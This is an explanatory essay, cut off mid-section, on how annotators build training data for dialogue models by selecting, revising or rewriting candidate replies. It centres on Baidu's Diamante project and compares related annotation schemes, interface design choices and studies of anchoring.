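# Collecting demonstrations and preferences for dialogue models by having annotators select or amend candidate replies

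## What it means to select or amend a model's replies

Dialogue models learn partly from examples that people supply. One way to collect these examples is to have a model propose several replies at each turn of a conversation and let an annotator accept one, edit one or write a new one. The resulting reply continues the conversation and later becomes training data. *Towards Boosting the Open-Domain Chatbot with Human Feedback* (Lu, Bao and colleagues, 2023) describes Diamante, a project that researchers at Baidu, the Chinese internet company, organised around this procedure.

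The paper's picture of the annotation screen shows a conversation about a cat. One speaker worries about the cat's digestion because he sometimes eats his own hairballs. The model gives seven candidate replies. One is "My cat eats hairballs, too." Another asks how old the cat is, another suggests cat grass, and another says that a cat who eats hairballs can have a hairball remedy. The longest mentions missing trace elements and recommends a vet. The annotator's own version is in the input box, ready to submit: "You can give him some hairball remedies. It's not a big problem."

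Annotators in Diamante could select a candidate unchanged, revise one, or rewrite, which means composing a reply themselves. Lu and colleagues do not label the action in the cat example, but the original Chinese screen makes it fairly plain that the annotator revised the hairball-remedy candidate. The final reply repeats a whole clause of that candidate word for word, drops its opening and adds the reassurance at the end.

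This small edit yields two kinds of data. The final reply, together with the conversation before it, is a demonstration for the model to imitate. Engineers use demonstrations in supervised fine-tuning (SFT), further training that raises the probability the model assigns to the demonstrated reply in that context. Because the annotator saw all seven candidates and sent something else, each candidate can also be matched with the final reply to form a preference pair, which is two replies to the same context with one marked as better. Developers can use many such pairs to train a preference scorer (most of the literature calls it a reward model), which takes a context and a reply and outputs a number. Training teaches it to give the preferred reply a higher number than the other. A chatbot with a scorer can generate a batch of replies and send the one that scores highest. *From Tokens To Agents*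 (2026), a guide to language models for researchers, describes a shortcut called direct preference optimization, which adjusts the language model on the comparisons without a separate scorer.

The preference in the cat example is implicit. Nobody asked the annotator to rate the reply suggesting a vet, and the record doesn't include a reason for passing over it. Perhaps it seemed alarmist, or too long for a chat. It may have been the best advice of the seven, but it can still enter training as the less preferred reply in a pair.

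### Earlier ways of collecting the data

Developers had been gathering demonstrations and preferences for years before Diamante, usually separately. The simplest method is to have people write whole conversations. For PersonaChat, an English dataset, the collectors gave pairs of crowdworkers short personal profiles and told them to chat naturally and get to know each other over six to eight turns. Hancock, Bordes and colleagues (2019), in *Learning from Dialogue after Deployment*, drew more than 145,000 examples from it. They noted that such data is expensive to collect in sufficient quantity, and that the setting can differ a good deal from the one in which the chatbot will eventually work. Written conversations also contain only one reply per context, so they show a model what to say but give it no worse reply for comparison.

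Annotators can also rate replies, which complements selecting or amending them. The best-documented case from the period just before Diamante is Google's chatbot LaMDA. In *LaMDA*, Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022) had crowdworkers hold 6,400 conversations with the model and asked other crowdworkers to judge each of its replies on three qualities. A reply is sensible if it fits the context and contradicts nothing said earlier. It is specific if it belongs to this context. "Me too" is a sensible answer to someone who loves Eurovision, but it isn't specific because it would fit almost anywhere. A reply is interesting if it would catch someone's attention or is witty or insightful. Five people judged every reply, and a quality counted as present when at least three said yes. Specificity and interestingness were included because a trivial program that answers every question with "I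 don't know" and every statement with "Ok" scores 70 percent on sensibleness.

Thoppilan and colleagues then trained LaMDA to predict these labels, along with separate ones for safety. At each turn the system generates several candidates, discards those with a poor predicted safety rating and ranks the rest by a weighted sum in which sensibleness counts three times as much as either of the other two qualities. This is a kind of preference scorer, built from absolute labels instead of pairs. But a label does not supply a better reply, so if five people agree that an answer is dull, the developers still have no interesting one to train on. When Lu and colleagues decided against the approach, they also objected that the labels were expensive to collect and that it was difficult to get people to agree on such fine distinctions.

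In one part of the LaMDA work, crowdworkers did edit the model's replies. When a reply made a factual claim that needed checking, they looked it up with a search tool and could then rewrite the claim so that a source supported it. Thoppilan and colleagues note that this differed from their other annotation tasks because the workers were correcting the output in a way the model could imitate. They collected 4,000 conversations this way. This is a narrow precedent for the revise action, because the edits served factual grounding and were meant to teach the model to consult a search tool.

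The usual reference point for ranking is OpenAI's InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). Annotators rank several replies to the same prompt by preference, and these rankings are used to train a preference scorer. Annotators therefore don't have to rate each reply on an absolute scale. But ranking doesn't improve the replies, so the top reply in a bad batch is still bad. InstructGPT therefore needed demonstrations from another source, and according to *From Tokens To Agents*, human annotators wrote roughly 13,000 of them.

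Another approach collects data from the people who talk to a deployed chatbot. Hancock and colleagues built a "self-feeding chatbot" that estimates at every turn how satisfied its partner is. While the estimate stays above a threshold, the partner's messages become new training examples. When it falls below, the bot apologises and asks what it should have said instead, and the answer goes into a second set of examples. In a sample of 200 such answers, 53 percent were replies the bot could have used verbatim. The rest were suggestions that contained a usable reply, instructions ("answer the question about having children!") or lists of options. After each correction the bot reset its history and asked for a new topic, so the conversation that had gone wrong was not continued. Hancock and colleagues never used the bot's own utterances as targets for imitation, because they had found that this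 made the model worse. Diamante does use selected candidates as targets, but these differ from raw model output in that an annotator has approved them.

*Learning New Skills after Deployment* (Xu, Ung and colleagues, 2022) came closer to Diamante. Crowdworkers pursued small tasks with chatbots that could search the internet, and marked each reply as satisfactory or not. If a reply was unsatisfactory, the worker described what was wrong and chose a cause from a list. When neither the search query nor the use of the results was to blame, the worker wrote a better reply and the conversation continued as though the bot had said it, which is nearly the same as the rewrite action in Diamante. In the first round of training data, workers found about 52 percent of some 38,500 bot utterances satisfactory and wrote a better reply for about 17 percent. Unlike Diamante's annotators, they saw only one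 reply, after the bot had already given it, and had no alternatives to choose from or build on.

Lu and colleagues criticise this family of methods on the grounds that canned requests for feedback interrupt the conversation and that real users include trolls. The interruption is obvious in the self-feeding chatbot but much milder in the later system, which lets the corrected conversation continue. The "users" in both experiments were paid crowdworkers, so the objection about trolls applies more to an open deployment than to the data these two teams collected.

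### The problems behind Diamante

Chit-chat models are dialogue models for open-ended social conversation rather than for completing tasks. Diamante started from the complaint that the larger ones could produce coherent replies, but people did not much enjoy talking to them. Lu and colleagues offer two explanations for this.

One problem is the training text. Private conversations are hard to collect in bulk, so developers train on social media comments and treat each thread as a dialogue. But a thread is a public group discussion, where people perform for an audience and drop in and out, so they write differently from two people messaging each other. Lu and colleagues print a conversation that their base model, PLATO-XL, held with itself. It opens with a question about favourite food, the reply asks whether the questioner is paying, and within a few turns the two sides are trading jokes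 about poison. The tone resembles that of a comment section, but Lu and colleagues chose the example, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

The other explanation is that a model typically outputs the reply to which it assigns the highest probability, and that probability reflects what was common in the training text, which may be bland and sometimes biased or unsafe. Lu and colleagues tested how far probability and preference diverge by mixing the annotator's final reply with the seven candidates and ranking all eight by generation probability. After SFT on Diamante's own demonstrations, the model ranked the annotator's reply first in 11.2 percent of cases, compared with 12.5 percent expected by chance. I would not read this as proof that probability is useless as a guide, since PLATO-XL generated the seven candidates and a closely related model will naturally assign them high probability.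 It does show that imitation alone had not taught the model to pick out the reply a person had settled on.

Annotated data already existed for English dialogue models. Blender's developers had fine-tuned it on four sets of annotated conversations, each aimed at a skill such as empathy or the use of knowledge, and LaMDA had its labelled replies. Little data of either kind existed in Chinese. In the first version of *Towards Boosting the Open-Domain Chatbot with Human Feedback*, Lu, Bao and colleagues (2022) describe the shortage as a Chinese one; in the 2023 version, they extend it to languages other than English. PLATO-XL, which had 11 billion parameters and was the largest Chinese dialogue model of its day, had been trained only on social-media comments.

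Having annotators select, revise or rewrite candidate replies addresses the shortage and both explanations. The final replies provide private-style conversation for SFT, and the rejected candidates supply preference pairs without a separate round of rating. Lu and colleagues believe the result is the first Chinese chit-chat dataset of annotated human-human conversations. "Human-human" overstates the human contribution, since annotators accepted the model's text unchanged for 18 percent of the utterances and edited it for another 41 percent.

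### From chatbots to general assistants

Developers of general assistants have since adopted parts of the method, mostly by adding an editing step to ranking. In *Baichuan Alignment Technical Report*, Lin, Yang and colleagues (2024) describe how Baichuan, another Chinese company, samples five replies to each prompt from its three strongest models. Annotators rank the replies and score them for helpfulness, fluency and safety. If even the best reply falls short of the standard, an annotator must edit it, sometimes with the help of a language model's critique, and the result is used as both SFT and preference data. Meta also let preference annotators edit the reply they preferred for Llama 3, according to *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025).

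*HelpSteer3* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes an NVIDIA dataset for which two groups of people divided the work. Three to five annotators first write a short assessment of a model's reply, opening with a verdict on how helpful it is. A separate pool of annotators then edits the reply to fit that feedback and summarises the changes. Replies that most assessors found perfectly helpful are not edited, because there is nothing to improve, and neither are those found not helpful at all, because they would need rewriting from the start. The editors therefore do only what Diamante calls revising. The released data contains feedback on 81,642 replies and edits of 14,461.

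Length probably partly explains this. Diamante's utterances average about 14 in length, presumably in Chinese characters, so writing a new one takes little work. The replies given to HelpSteer3's editors averaged more than 1,600 characters. The purposes also differ. Wang and colleagues used the edits to train a separate editing model, which improves another model's draft before the user sees it, whereas Baidu trained the chatbot itself on the final replies.

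Comparison without editing is still widely used. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) report in *HelpSteer3-Preference* that the same NVIDIA group collected 40,476 preference judgements on replies from the HelpSteer3 collection, with annotators comparing two replies on a scale from much worse to much better. For *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025), annotators ranked three outputs per prompt to produce a dataset of 150,000 examples. *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025) uses a method between comparison and editing, in which annotators highlight the passages they like or dislike and each highlighted fault leads to one targeted revision.

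Some of the newest work collects edits that people make in their ordinary jobs. In *Actionable Feedback* (2026), clinicians correct a model's drafts of hospital notes, and the corrected notes become training data. SFT on them made the model's notes more like those clinicians write but less faithful to the records the model had been given, possibly because clinicians add things they know from elsewhere. This specialist use is little evidence of how the large laboratories train their assistants. Wang and colleagues observe in *HelpSteer3-Preference* that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists for annotation in 2025, but that does not show whether those specialists edit replies or only compare them.

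## Setting up the conversation, the candidates and the interface

A Diamante conversation begins on a screen with an empty dialogue panel and a few suggested topics. The original Chinese interface offers three at a time, each pairing a broad field with a narrower subject, such as games with e-sports streamers, music with Chinese pop, and sport with domestic football. A button replaces them with others. The suggestions served only as inspiration, and Lu and colleagues encouraged annotators to open with anything that interested them. In the cat conversation, the annotator opened by complaining that the cat had started shedding everywhere and asking what to do.

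PLATO-XL then generates candidate replies from the conversation so far, and seven of them replace the topic suggestions. Clicking one copies it into the input box, where the annotator can submit or revise it. The final reply joins the conversation, PLATO-XL generates seven more candidates from the longer context, and the annotator chooses again.

This continues for at least seven rounds. A round seems to mean one utterance from each speaker, since Lu and colleagues describe their ten-utterance sample conversations as five rounds long. Diamante's conversations average 14.3 utterances, so most annotators must have stopped at the minimum or soon after.

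The 147 annotators produced 6,838 conversations containing 98,115 utterances, an average of about 47 conversations each. If every utterance after the opening had its seven candidates, the annotators saw about 640,000 machine-written replies. Lu and colleagues monitored the share of potentially unsafe candidates, which stayed below 1 percent.

Selected, revised and rewritten utterances add up to 100 percent of the dataset, so the openings can only be included if they count as rewrites. If they do, annotators wrote about 37 percent of the actual replies from scratch, rather than 41 percent.

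### Top-k sampling

A language model writes a reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. A system that always picks the most probable token will write the same reply every time, so it can't produce the seven different replies an annotator needs to choose from.

Top-k sampling adds a controlled amount of randomness. At each step the system keeps only the k most probable tokens, divides their probabilities by their sum so that they add up to one, and draws a token at random according to the new probabilities. Suppose k is 3 and the reply so far is "Feed him some". If the model gives "hairball" a probability of 0.4, "grass" 0.2 and "pumpkin" 0.2, dividing by their sum of 0.8 raises these to 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. The other 0.2 belonged to thousands of unlikely tokens, which the system can no longer pick.

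The chosen token becomes part of the context for the next step, so two replies that diverge early can end up quite different. Replies sampled with a small k resemble each other, and increasing k produces more variety but also more odd replies. Lu and colleagues set k to 10 in the finished chatbot, which samples 20 replies on each turn. They don't give the value of k for the collection stage or say whether PLATO-XL sampled exactly seven replies each time or a larger batch from which they took seven.

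### One annotator or two

Lu and colleagues call their data human-human conversation, which suggests two people, but they don't state how many worked on each conversation. One annotator seems to have played both parts, with seven candidates on every turn after the first. The interface's user is told to write an opening and then to reply with the help of the candidates. In the cat example, the reply in the input box belongs to the other speaker, who is answering the person who wrote the opening. Two annotators taking turns on a shared screen would also fit this evidence, but Lu and colleagues never mention pairing people up.

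This is the easier arrangement to organise, because nobody has to wait for a partner to type, and every reply on either side comes with candidates to compare it with. The drawback is that the annotator knows what both speakers are thinking, so questions tend to get the answers the annotator had in mind, misunderstandings don't arise, and the two speakers will probably share a vocabulary and a sense of humour. This is a problem for a project meant to collect something like private conversation.

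In *Can You Put it All Together*, Smith, Williamson and colleagues (2020) paired crowdworkers to build BlendedSkillTalk, an English dataset of 6,808 conversations. Each worker was given a couple of sentences of invented biography that their partner could not see. One of the pair, the guided speaker, saw three suggested replies at every turn and could use, modify or ignore them, while the unguided speaker saw none. Guided speakers took up a suggestion in 20.5 percent of their utterances, whereas Diamante's annotators selected or revised a candidate in 59 percent. The gap is hard to interpret because the models behind BlendedSkillTalk were far smaller than PLATO-XL and could only retrieve lines from existing datasets, and because a person with a real partner may have had more to say unprompted.

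The suggestions somewhat influenced the unguided speakers too. Smith and colleagues trained a classifier to sort utterances by the dataset they most resembled, and found that the unguided speaker matched the mode of the guided speaker's last utterance 46.1 percent of the time, against 33.3 percent by chance. Some of this is just how people talk, since one anecdote invites another, but the model can still indirectly affect a speaker who sees no suggestions.

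Whether to show candidate replies for one speaker or both depends on what the developers want to train. For a chit-chat model, either speaker's replies can serve as demonstrations, so it makes sense to show candidates for both, and two people could talk to each other with candidates for each. For an assistant, only the assistant's replies matter as demonstrations, so the annotator can write the user's messages unaided and select or amend only the assistant's replies.

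### Who supplies the openings

There is good reason to let annotators pick the subject, as Diamante did, because they will usually have something to say about it. However, this gives the developers less control over what the conversations are about.

By contrast, Smith and colleagues began each conversation with two utterances from one of three existing datasets, which cover personal background, emotional situations and factual knowledge. Their classifier assigned 44.2 percent of the unguided speakers' utterances to the emotional category when the opening came from the emotional dataset, but 17.1 percent when it came from the knowledge dataset. The opening therefore influenced much of what followed, although most conversations went on to mix the categories.

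Assigned openings are therefore an effective way to fill a known gap in a dataset. However, a worker who has to continue a stranger's exchange about video game design may know nothing about it. Smith and colleagues tried to reduce this problem by choosing biographies that suited the topic whenever the opening came from the knowledge dataset. Topic suggestions that annotators can decline are a reasonable compromise, and developers could weight them towards subjects that rarely came up in earlier conversations.

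### Making the candidates differ

The seven candidates for the cat conversation contain about five ideas. In two replies the speaker says that their cat eats hairballs too, and in another two they recommend a hairball remedy. Lu and colleagues used top-k sampling to vary the content and direction of the conversation, but sampling tokens at random is better at varying the wording than the substance.

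The best evidence for this comes from general assistants. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) studied whether the replies that annotators choose between reflect the range of what people prefer. It took 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel advice or help with writing, and examined how 21 language models answered the ones that could bring out differences in values, namely tradition and religion versus secular reasoning, and security versus self-expression. When four replies were sampled independently from one model, on average only 15 percent of sets had at least one reply that leaned towards tradition, and 30 percent had at least one that leaned towards security. Raising the temperature, which makes the choice of tokens more random, did not consistently widen the range.

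Adding more models helped little, because all 21 leaned the same way. Asking a single model for all four replies at once, with the instruction to "Generate four responses that represent diverse values," raised coverage of traditional replies to 60 percent and of security-minded ones to 53 percent. Zhang and colleagues call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of reply in the set makes another of the same kind less likely. In training, models also learned the less common preferences much better from one model's deliberately varied replies than from independent samples of all 21.

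These figures measure variety in values, which the prompt asked for, and a language model did the classifying. They don't show that the same prompt would produce livelier small talk. Baidu could hardly have used it in 2022, since PLATO-XL had learned from social media comments, not instructions. A developer with a model like PLATO-XL could sample a few dozen replies and discard near-duplicates. With a current model, it takes little effort to first try asking for several replies that differ in a named respect (one that asks a question, one that offers an experience, one that disagrees).

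Using several generating models can still be worthwhile. In BlendedSkillTalk, each of the three suggestions came from a model trained on a different dataset, so the guided speaker usually had a personal, an empathetic and a factual option. Workers used all three types, the empathetic ones most often. These models were designed to differ, unlike Meta's 21 general assistants. Baidu used only the model under training, which has the advantage that the rejected candidates are that model's own mistakes. With a mixture of models, the worse reply in some comparisons is one that the trained model would never have written.

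### How many candidates to show

Lu and colleagues do not explain why they chose seven, and they tested no other number. Research on writing tools offers some guidance. In *The Impact of Multiple Parallel Phrase Suggestions on Email Input*, Buschek, Zürn and Eiband (2021) had 156 people write four short emails each, such as a birthday message to a manager. A language model suggested continuations of up to four words, which appeared beneath the text whenever the writer paused for a quarter of a second. Each person wrote one email with no suggestions, one with a single suggestion, one with three and one with six, in a balanced order.

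| Suggestions shown | 0 | 1 | 3 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to write the email (seconds) | 196 | 188 | 209 | 247 |
| Lists from which the writer accepted and kept a suggestion | – | 10% | 15% | 19% |
| Accepted suggestions that the writer then modified | – | 26% | 20% | 18% |
| Time to find and accept a suggestion (seconds) | – | 2.4 | 4.0 | 5.5 |
| Words in the email that came from suggestions | – | 14.7 | 21.5 | 19.7 |

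Writers shown more suggestions were more likely to find a usable one and less likely to need to change it. Going from one suggestion to three raised acceptance by five percentage points, but going from three to six added only four. For native English speakers, the estimated gain over a single suggestion in the statistical model was about 50 percent with either three or six, while non-native speakers benefited further from six. People wrote significantly more slowly with six suggestions than with one or none, but the other differences in writing time could be due to chance. Sixty-two percent of participants thought three suggestions was the right number, compared with 44 percent for six and 34 percent for one.

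Buschek and colleagues estimate that each suggestion beyond the first adds about 610 milliseconds to the search. Extending their linear estimate to seven suggestions gives roughly six seconds per turn, which is probably too low for Diamante because its candidates are whole replies rather than four-word fragments.

Later experiments broadly agree. *Choice Over Control* (2023) reports on 129 people who wrote short stories and arguments with zero, one or three suggestions, which they had to request with a key press. Participants accepted a suggestion in 55 percent of requests when shown one and 74 percent when shown three. They also found single suggestions more distracting and thought these needed more manual editing. Acceptance was far higher than in the email study, probably largely because people are more willing to use help they have asked for. Diamante lies somewhere between the two studies,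 since the candidates appear automatically but the annotator's job is to deal with them.

*Comparing Sentence-Level Suggestions to Message-Level Suggestions in AI-Mediated Communication* (2023) covers replies to emails, which are closer to dialogue. People who received suggestions one sentence at a time did not finish significantly faster than people writing unaided. According to the paper, they may have lost the time saved on typing by choosing between suggestions and waiting for some that turned out to be useless. This favours Diamante's practice of proposing complete replies, where annotators make one choice per turn instead of several.

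None of these experiments used the rejected suggestions, but data collection can. In Diamante, a rejected candidate can become the less preferred reply in a preference pair, so a longer list may be worthwhile even when the last few candidates rarely become the final reply.

That argument assumes that annotators read the whole list. *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust* (2025) describes an experiment in which some people received many answers from a language model and others received one. Measured mental effort did not differ significantly between the two groups, and one explanation offered is that people did not engage thoroughly with all the answers. If an annotator reads only the first three of seven candidates and submits the third, the other four will be recorded as rejected even though the annotator never judged them. Three or four distinct candidates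 that people actually read may well be more useful than seven that they skim.

### Order and scores

Writers in the email study by Buschek and colleagues chose suggestions near the top of the list more often than those further down. With six suggestions on the screen, they chose 5.8 percent of those in first place, 2.8 percent of those in third and 1.6 percent of those in sixth. But the suggestions were listed in order of the probability the model gave them, so the higher rates at the top could be due to position, better text or both.

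A data collector can avoid this problem by shuffling the candidates on every turn. Position will still influence individual choices, but it won't favour the same kind of reply each time. Lu and colleagues do not report how they ordered their candidates.

Showing annotators the model's scores would be a worse mistake, because some will defer to them. The resulting preferences would partly repeat the model's own rankings, when the purpose of collecting them is to find out where people disagree with the model. The Diamante screen shows plain text without scores. Scores are better used before annotators see the candidates, for instance to remove unsafe or garbled ones.

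### Choosing between anonymous bots

*GLM-Dialog* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduces a Chinese dialogue model that can consult a search engine, and a tool for comparing it with rival models. The tool resembles Diamante, except that people can't edit the replies. A person writes a message and several chatbots answer it. Their replies appear in shuffled order without the bots' names, and the person continues the conversation from whichever reply seems best. That reply enters the history that all the bots receive on the next turn, and the bot that wrote it gets a point.

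The experiment used six bots, although the paper's illustration shows three. Twenty annotators made 10,000 selections and chose GLM-Dialog most often. They could think of their own openings or press a "topic tips" button, which drew one at random from three Chinese datasets, including Diamante. Only conversations of more than five turns counted.

For evaluation, a shared conversation is a clear improvement on testing each bot separately. In the more conventional test that the same researchers ran, three annotators held 150 conversations with every model, and another three scored the results on seven criteria. Separate conversations take different directions, so one bot may face harder questions than another, and raters differ in how generous they are. In the shared conversation, all the bots answer the same message after the same history, and the annotator only has to choose the reply to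 continue with.

Because the history is shared, though, a weak bot continues a conversation made mostly of other bots' better replies and does not have to recover from its own mistakes. The tool therefore measures the quality of a bot's next reply, which can differ from how well the bot would sustain a conversation alone.

Zhang and colleagues' tool is a much poorer source of demonstrations than Diamante. They describe no way to edit a reply or write a new one, so no turn can be better than the best bot's reply. If all six replies are dull, the annotator still has to continue with one of them or close the conversation, and a reluctant selection looks the same in the data as an enthusiastic one. Diamante's annotators revised or rewrote 82 percent of utterances, which gives some idea of how often the best candidate fell short, though a newer model would presumably do better. The selections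 do imply preferences. With six bots, each selection ranks one reply above five others, so 10,000 selections could yield up to 50,000 pairs.

The two designs are easy to combine. A developer could fill Diamante's candidate list with replies from several anonymous models and keep the revise and rewrite actions. The same annotations would then rank the models and provide demonstrations that improve on all their replies.

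### What to record

Whatever the design, the interface has to save more than the finished conversation. One record per turn should contain the following.

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Context | All earlier utterances, in order, with their speakers |
| Candidates | The full text of every candidate, in the order displayed |
| Generating model | The model and version behind each candidate, with its sampling settings |
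| Action | Select, revise or rewrite |
| Source candidate | The candidate that the annotator picked in order to revise it |
| Final reply | The text that entered the conversation |
| Time spent | The interval from the appearance of the candidates to submission |

Developers who save only the context and the final reply keep the demonstrations but lose the preferences. Saving the order in which candidates were displayed lets them check later whether annotators favoured the top of the list. If annotators can request new candidates, the interface should also save the earlier batch, because they rejected every reply in it.

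The source candidate is easy to overlook because one can often guess it from the text, as in the cat example, but the guess becomes unreliable after a heavier edit. Recording the source matters because it shows which candidate the annotator thought worth keeping in part and which six they passed over. Diamante's interface copies a candidate when the annotator clicks it, so recording the source only requires logging the click.

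Clicks also show that the action field can be ambiguous. An annotator can copy a candidate, delete all but two words and type something else, and Lu and colleagues do not say where they drew the line between a revision like that and a rewrite. If the record includes every click and both texts, later users of the data can draw the line themselves.

Loading time needs to be logged separately from selection time, because otherwise a delay caused by a slow server can be mistaken for deliberation by the annotator. Buschek and colleagues logged the two separately in their email study, where suggestions took more than a second to load on average in a pilot. Accurate timing shows how long each action takes and can also help identify rejections to distrust, since someone who submits a reply two seconds after seven candidates appear has not read them all.

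## Instructing annotators and checking their choices and edits

Even a complete log is hard to interpret if annotators have different ideas about when to select, revise or rewrite. Lu and colleagues wrote detailed guidelines for Diamante but published only a short description of each action. Annotators could select a candidate they thought appropriate. They could revise their preferred candidate if it had a defect, such as inconsistency or a lack of appeal, and they had to write their own reply if no candidate was appropriate. Two conscientious annotators could follow this description and still treat many turns differently, because one may find a reply appropriate that the other finds dull.

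Rules that leave less room for this might read as follows:

- Select a candidate if you would send it exactly as it stands.
- Revise a candidate if it contains something worth keeping and you can name the fault you are correcting.
- Rewrite if no candidate contains anything worth keeping.

Suppose one speaker mentioned early in a conversation that she is vegetarian. The other now writes, "I finished my first half marathon on Sunday and my legs are killing me," and the annotator has to answer as the vegetarian.

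One candidate, "That's great," is coherent and harmless but gives the runner nothing to respond to. The annotator can name that fault, so she should revise the reply, perhaps to "That's great! Did you run the whole way?" The instructions shouldn't demand this at every turn, though, because real conversations contain plenty of dull replies, and Lu and colleagues suspect that their annotators found it hard to be engaging in every round. The annotator can leave a plain reply unchanged if the other speaker obviously has more to say.

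Another candidate is "Well done! I always have a steak after a long run." This reply is livelier and therefore riskier, because an annotator who compares it only with the last message will miss the contradiction. She should never select it, but she can revise it by changing the steak to a huge bowl of noodles. If the candidate were a long story about a steakhouse, correcting it would leave nothing of the original, so she should rewrite it. An annotator who plays both speakers also has to keep track of who said what.

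The last candidate is "Take double the painkillers and go for another run tomorrow." The idea itself is bad, so the annotator should rewrite the reply as something like "Ouch. Take a few days off before you run again." Changing "double the painkillers" to "a few extra painkillers" would keep the harmful advice.

Annotators need practice with potentially unsafe candidates because they seldom see them. The average Diamante annotator saw fewer than 45 over the whole project. In a separate exercise, Lu and colleagues had annotators provoke PLATO-XL into unsafe replies on sensitive topics, including self-harm, discrimination and conspiracy theories, and then amend those replies to make them safe. They used the resulting 1,000 examples to test the finished chatbot, but similar examples would also be good for training annotators.

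The scale that Lu and colleagues wrote for judging chatbots, which scores each quality from 0 to 2, could set a minimum standard. A reply that obviously conflicts with the context gets 0 for coherence, and one with harmful, biased or misleading content gets 0 for safety. A project could forbid any final reply that would score 0 on either, but allow an occasional reply that is a bit boring.

### How much to edit

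At Baichuan, Lin and colleagues have annotators edit only when all five replies to a prompt score low, even if they can think of an improvement in other cases. Beforehand, they use a language model as a judge to remove prompts whose replies all score well or nearly the same, so annotators spend their time on prompts that need a decision. When a reply contains a factual or logical error, annotators highlight the faulty passage and add a note about it.

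This rule discourages annotators from polishing acceptable replies. It also makes edits easier to interpret, because an edit implies that every available reply fell short. But its effect depends on the threshold for an acceptable reply, which Lin and colleagues don't give. "That's great" would arguably score well enough on helpfulness, fluency and safety to pass. A chit-chat project using this rule would also need to score how interesting replies are, or it would collect a lot of dull ones.

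*Beemo* (Artemova, Lucas and colleagues, 2024) limited the size of the edit instead. For this dataset, which tests detectors of machine-written text, 25 experienced annotators improved replies from ten language models. The guidelines told them to change 20 to 40 percent of each text. They could click "Already perfect" to skip a reply that needed no changes, or "Too bad" to reject one that needed more. Rejection was allowed because a real user who got a very poor answer would probably ask the assistant for another.

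The editors changed about 70 percent of the text on average, 30 percentage points above the upper limit of the recommended range, though they mostly kept the core content of the replies. They reported that the range was hard to keep to and that replacing a whole section often worked better than mending parts of it. The guidelines only recommended the range, but the editors were professionals and two lead editors checked every submission, so a percentage is probably not a rule that people can apply while they write. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, which edited the same texts, also exceeded the range when their prompts specified it.

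A percentage makes even less sense for chit-chat, which was not among Beemo's categories. For an average Diamante utterance of 14 characters, 20 to 40 percent is three to six characters, so replacing the steak with noodles might already reach the limit. The two buttons are more useful, since "Already perfect" corresponds to selecting a reply and "Too bad" to rewriting it. However, Artemova and colleagues discarded both kinds of reply, while a conversation needs a reply at every turn.

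### What the action shares reveal

In Diamante, annotators selected one of the seven candidates on 18 percent of turns, revised one on 41 percent, and rewrote the reply on 41 percent. These shares imply that on most turns at least one candidate was good enough to use or build on, but that annotators seldom wanted to send one unchanged.

The 18 percent figure depends heavily on what annotators think their job is, so it doesn't measure only the quality of PLATO-XL's replies. The crowdworkers in the study by Xu and colleagues were satisfied with about half of the single replies they saw, whereas Diamante's annotators had seven to choose from and accepted one unchanged far less often. Differences between the models and the conversations may explain part of this gap. The instructions may too, since Lu and colleagues asked for safe and engaging replies and described revising as a way to improve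 a candidate the annotator already preferred. A rewrite also doesn't prove that the candidates were bad, because the annotator may just have had something else to say.

The shares are an even poorer measure of effort. A revision can add one word or replace nearly the whole sentence, and Lu and colleagues don't report how large the edits were or how long they took. Selecting a reply takes one click, but deciding between two good candidates may take longer than typing a short reply such as "Did you run the whole way?" An annotator who reads all seven candidates and then writes a new reply has done more work than someone who wrote one without seeing any candidates.

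Lu and colleagues don't publish shares for individual annotators, which would be more informative than the overall figures. If everyone selected about 18 percent, the shares would reflect the candidates and a common understanding of the rules, but if some people selected 60 percent and others almost nothing, the shares would mostly reflect personal habits.

### Quality control in Diamante

Baidu recruited its annotators through a company that specialises in data annotation. The annotators had done such work before and had at least a high-school education, but the company cited privacy rules and gave no details of their age, gender or ethnicity. Candidates had to pass an admission test. While working, annotators could ask questions in a shared online room, and the researchers regularly reviewed their output. After collection, data experts read every conversation and removed any that even one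 of them thought ineligible.

Giving each expert a veto catches more faults than a majority vote but also discards more good conversations. Lu and colleagues don't say how many experts read each conversation, but suppose three did, and each independently noticed a fault 70 percent of the time and objected to a good conversation 5 percent of the time. A veto would then remove 97 percent of the faulty conversations and 14 percent of the good ones, compared with 78 percent and less than 1 percent for a majority vote. The veto is defensible for a public dataset of a few thousand conversations, where a single offensive one could cause embarrassment.

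It is crude, however, because one bad reply near the end means discarding about 14 utterances. A less wasteful version would keep only the turns before the bad reply, as long as there were enough of them.

It is hard to judge how well these controls worked because Lu and colleagues report no pass rate for the admission test, no number of removals and no measure of agreement between the experts. In the final review, an expert reading a finished conversation can spot an unsafe or incoherent reply, but cannot tell if the annotator accepted the top candidate every time, because the conversation may still read well.

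### Anchoring

Even careful annotators can be subject to anchoring, in which seeing a suggestion influences a person's own judgement or wording. An annotator who reads "My cat eats hairballs, too" before thinking of a reply may accept it, although she would never have written it. Or she may reject it and write her own reply, but still make it about her cat. Accepting the suggestion makes the model's replies look more popular than they are, while her own reply is less independent than it seems. If anchoring affects many annotators, it could also make the whole collection less varied.

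The clearest measurements come from labelling, where people assign categories to a text instead of writing one. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) recruited 410 crowdworkers, who made more than 7,000 annotations. The main experiment used 200 excerpts from conversations in New York about COVID-19 and vaccines. Five people annotated each excerpt, marking which of 20 themes it contained. Some annotators saw no suggestions, some saw labels from GPT-4 listed below the text, with or without a note that they came from AI, and some saw GPT-4's labels already highlighted in the form.

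Annotators working unaided chose 40 percent of the labels GPT-4 suggested, where a label counted as chosen if at least three of the five annotators agreed on it. Those who saw the suggestions chose 81 to 87 percent, depending on how the interface presented them. All five annotators agreed with a suggestion 8 percent of the time when unaided and 38 percent of the time when the interface highlighted it. Unaided annotators found one theme, that people based their vaccine decisions on data, in 4 excerpts, while those who saw GPT-4's list found it in 19.

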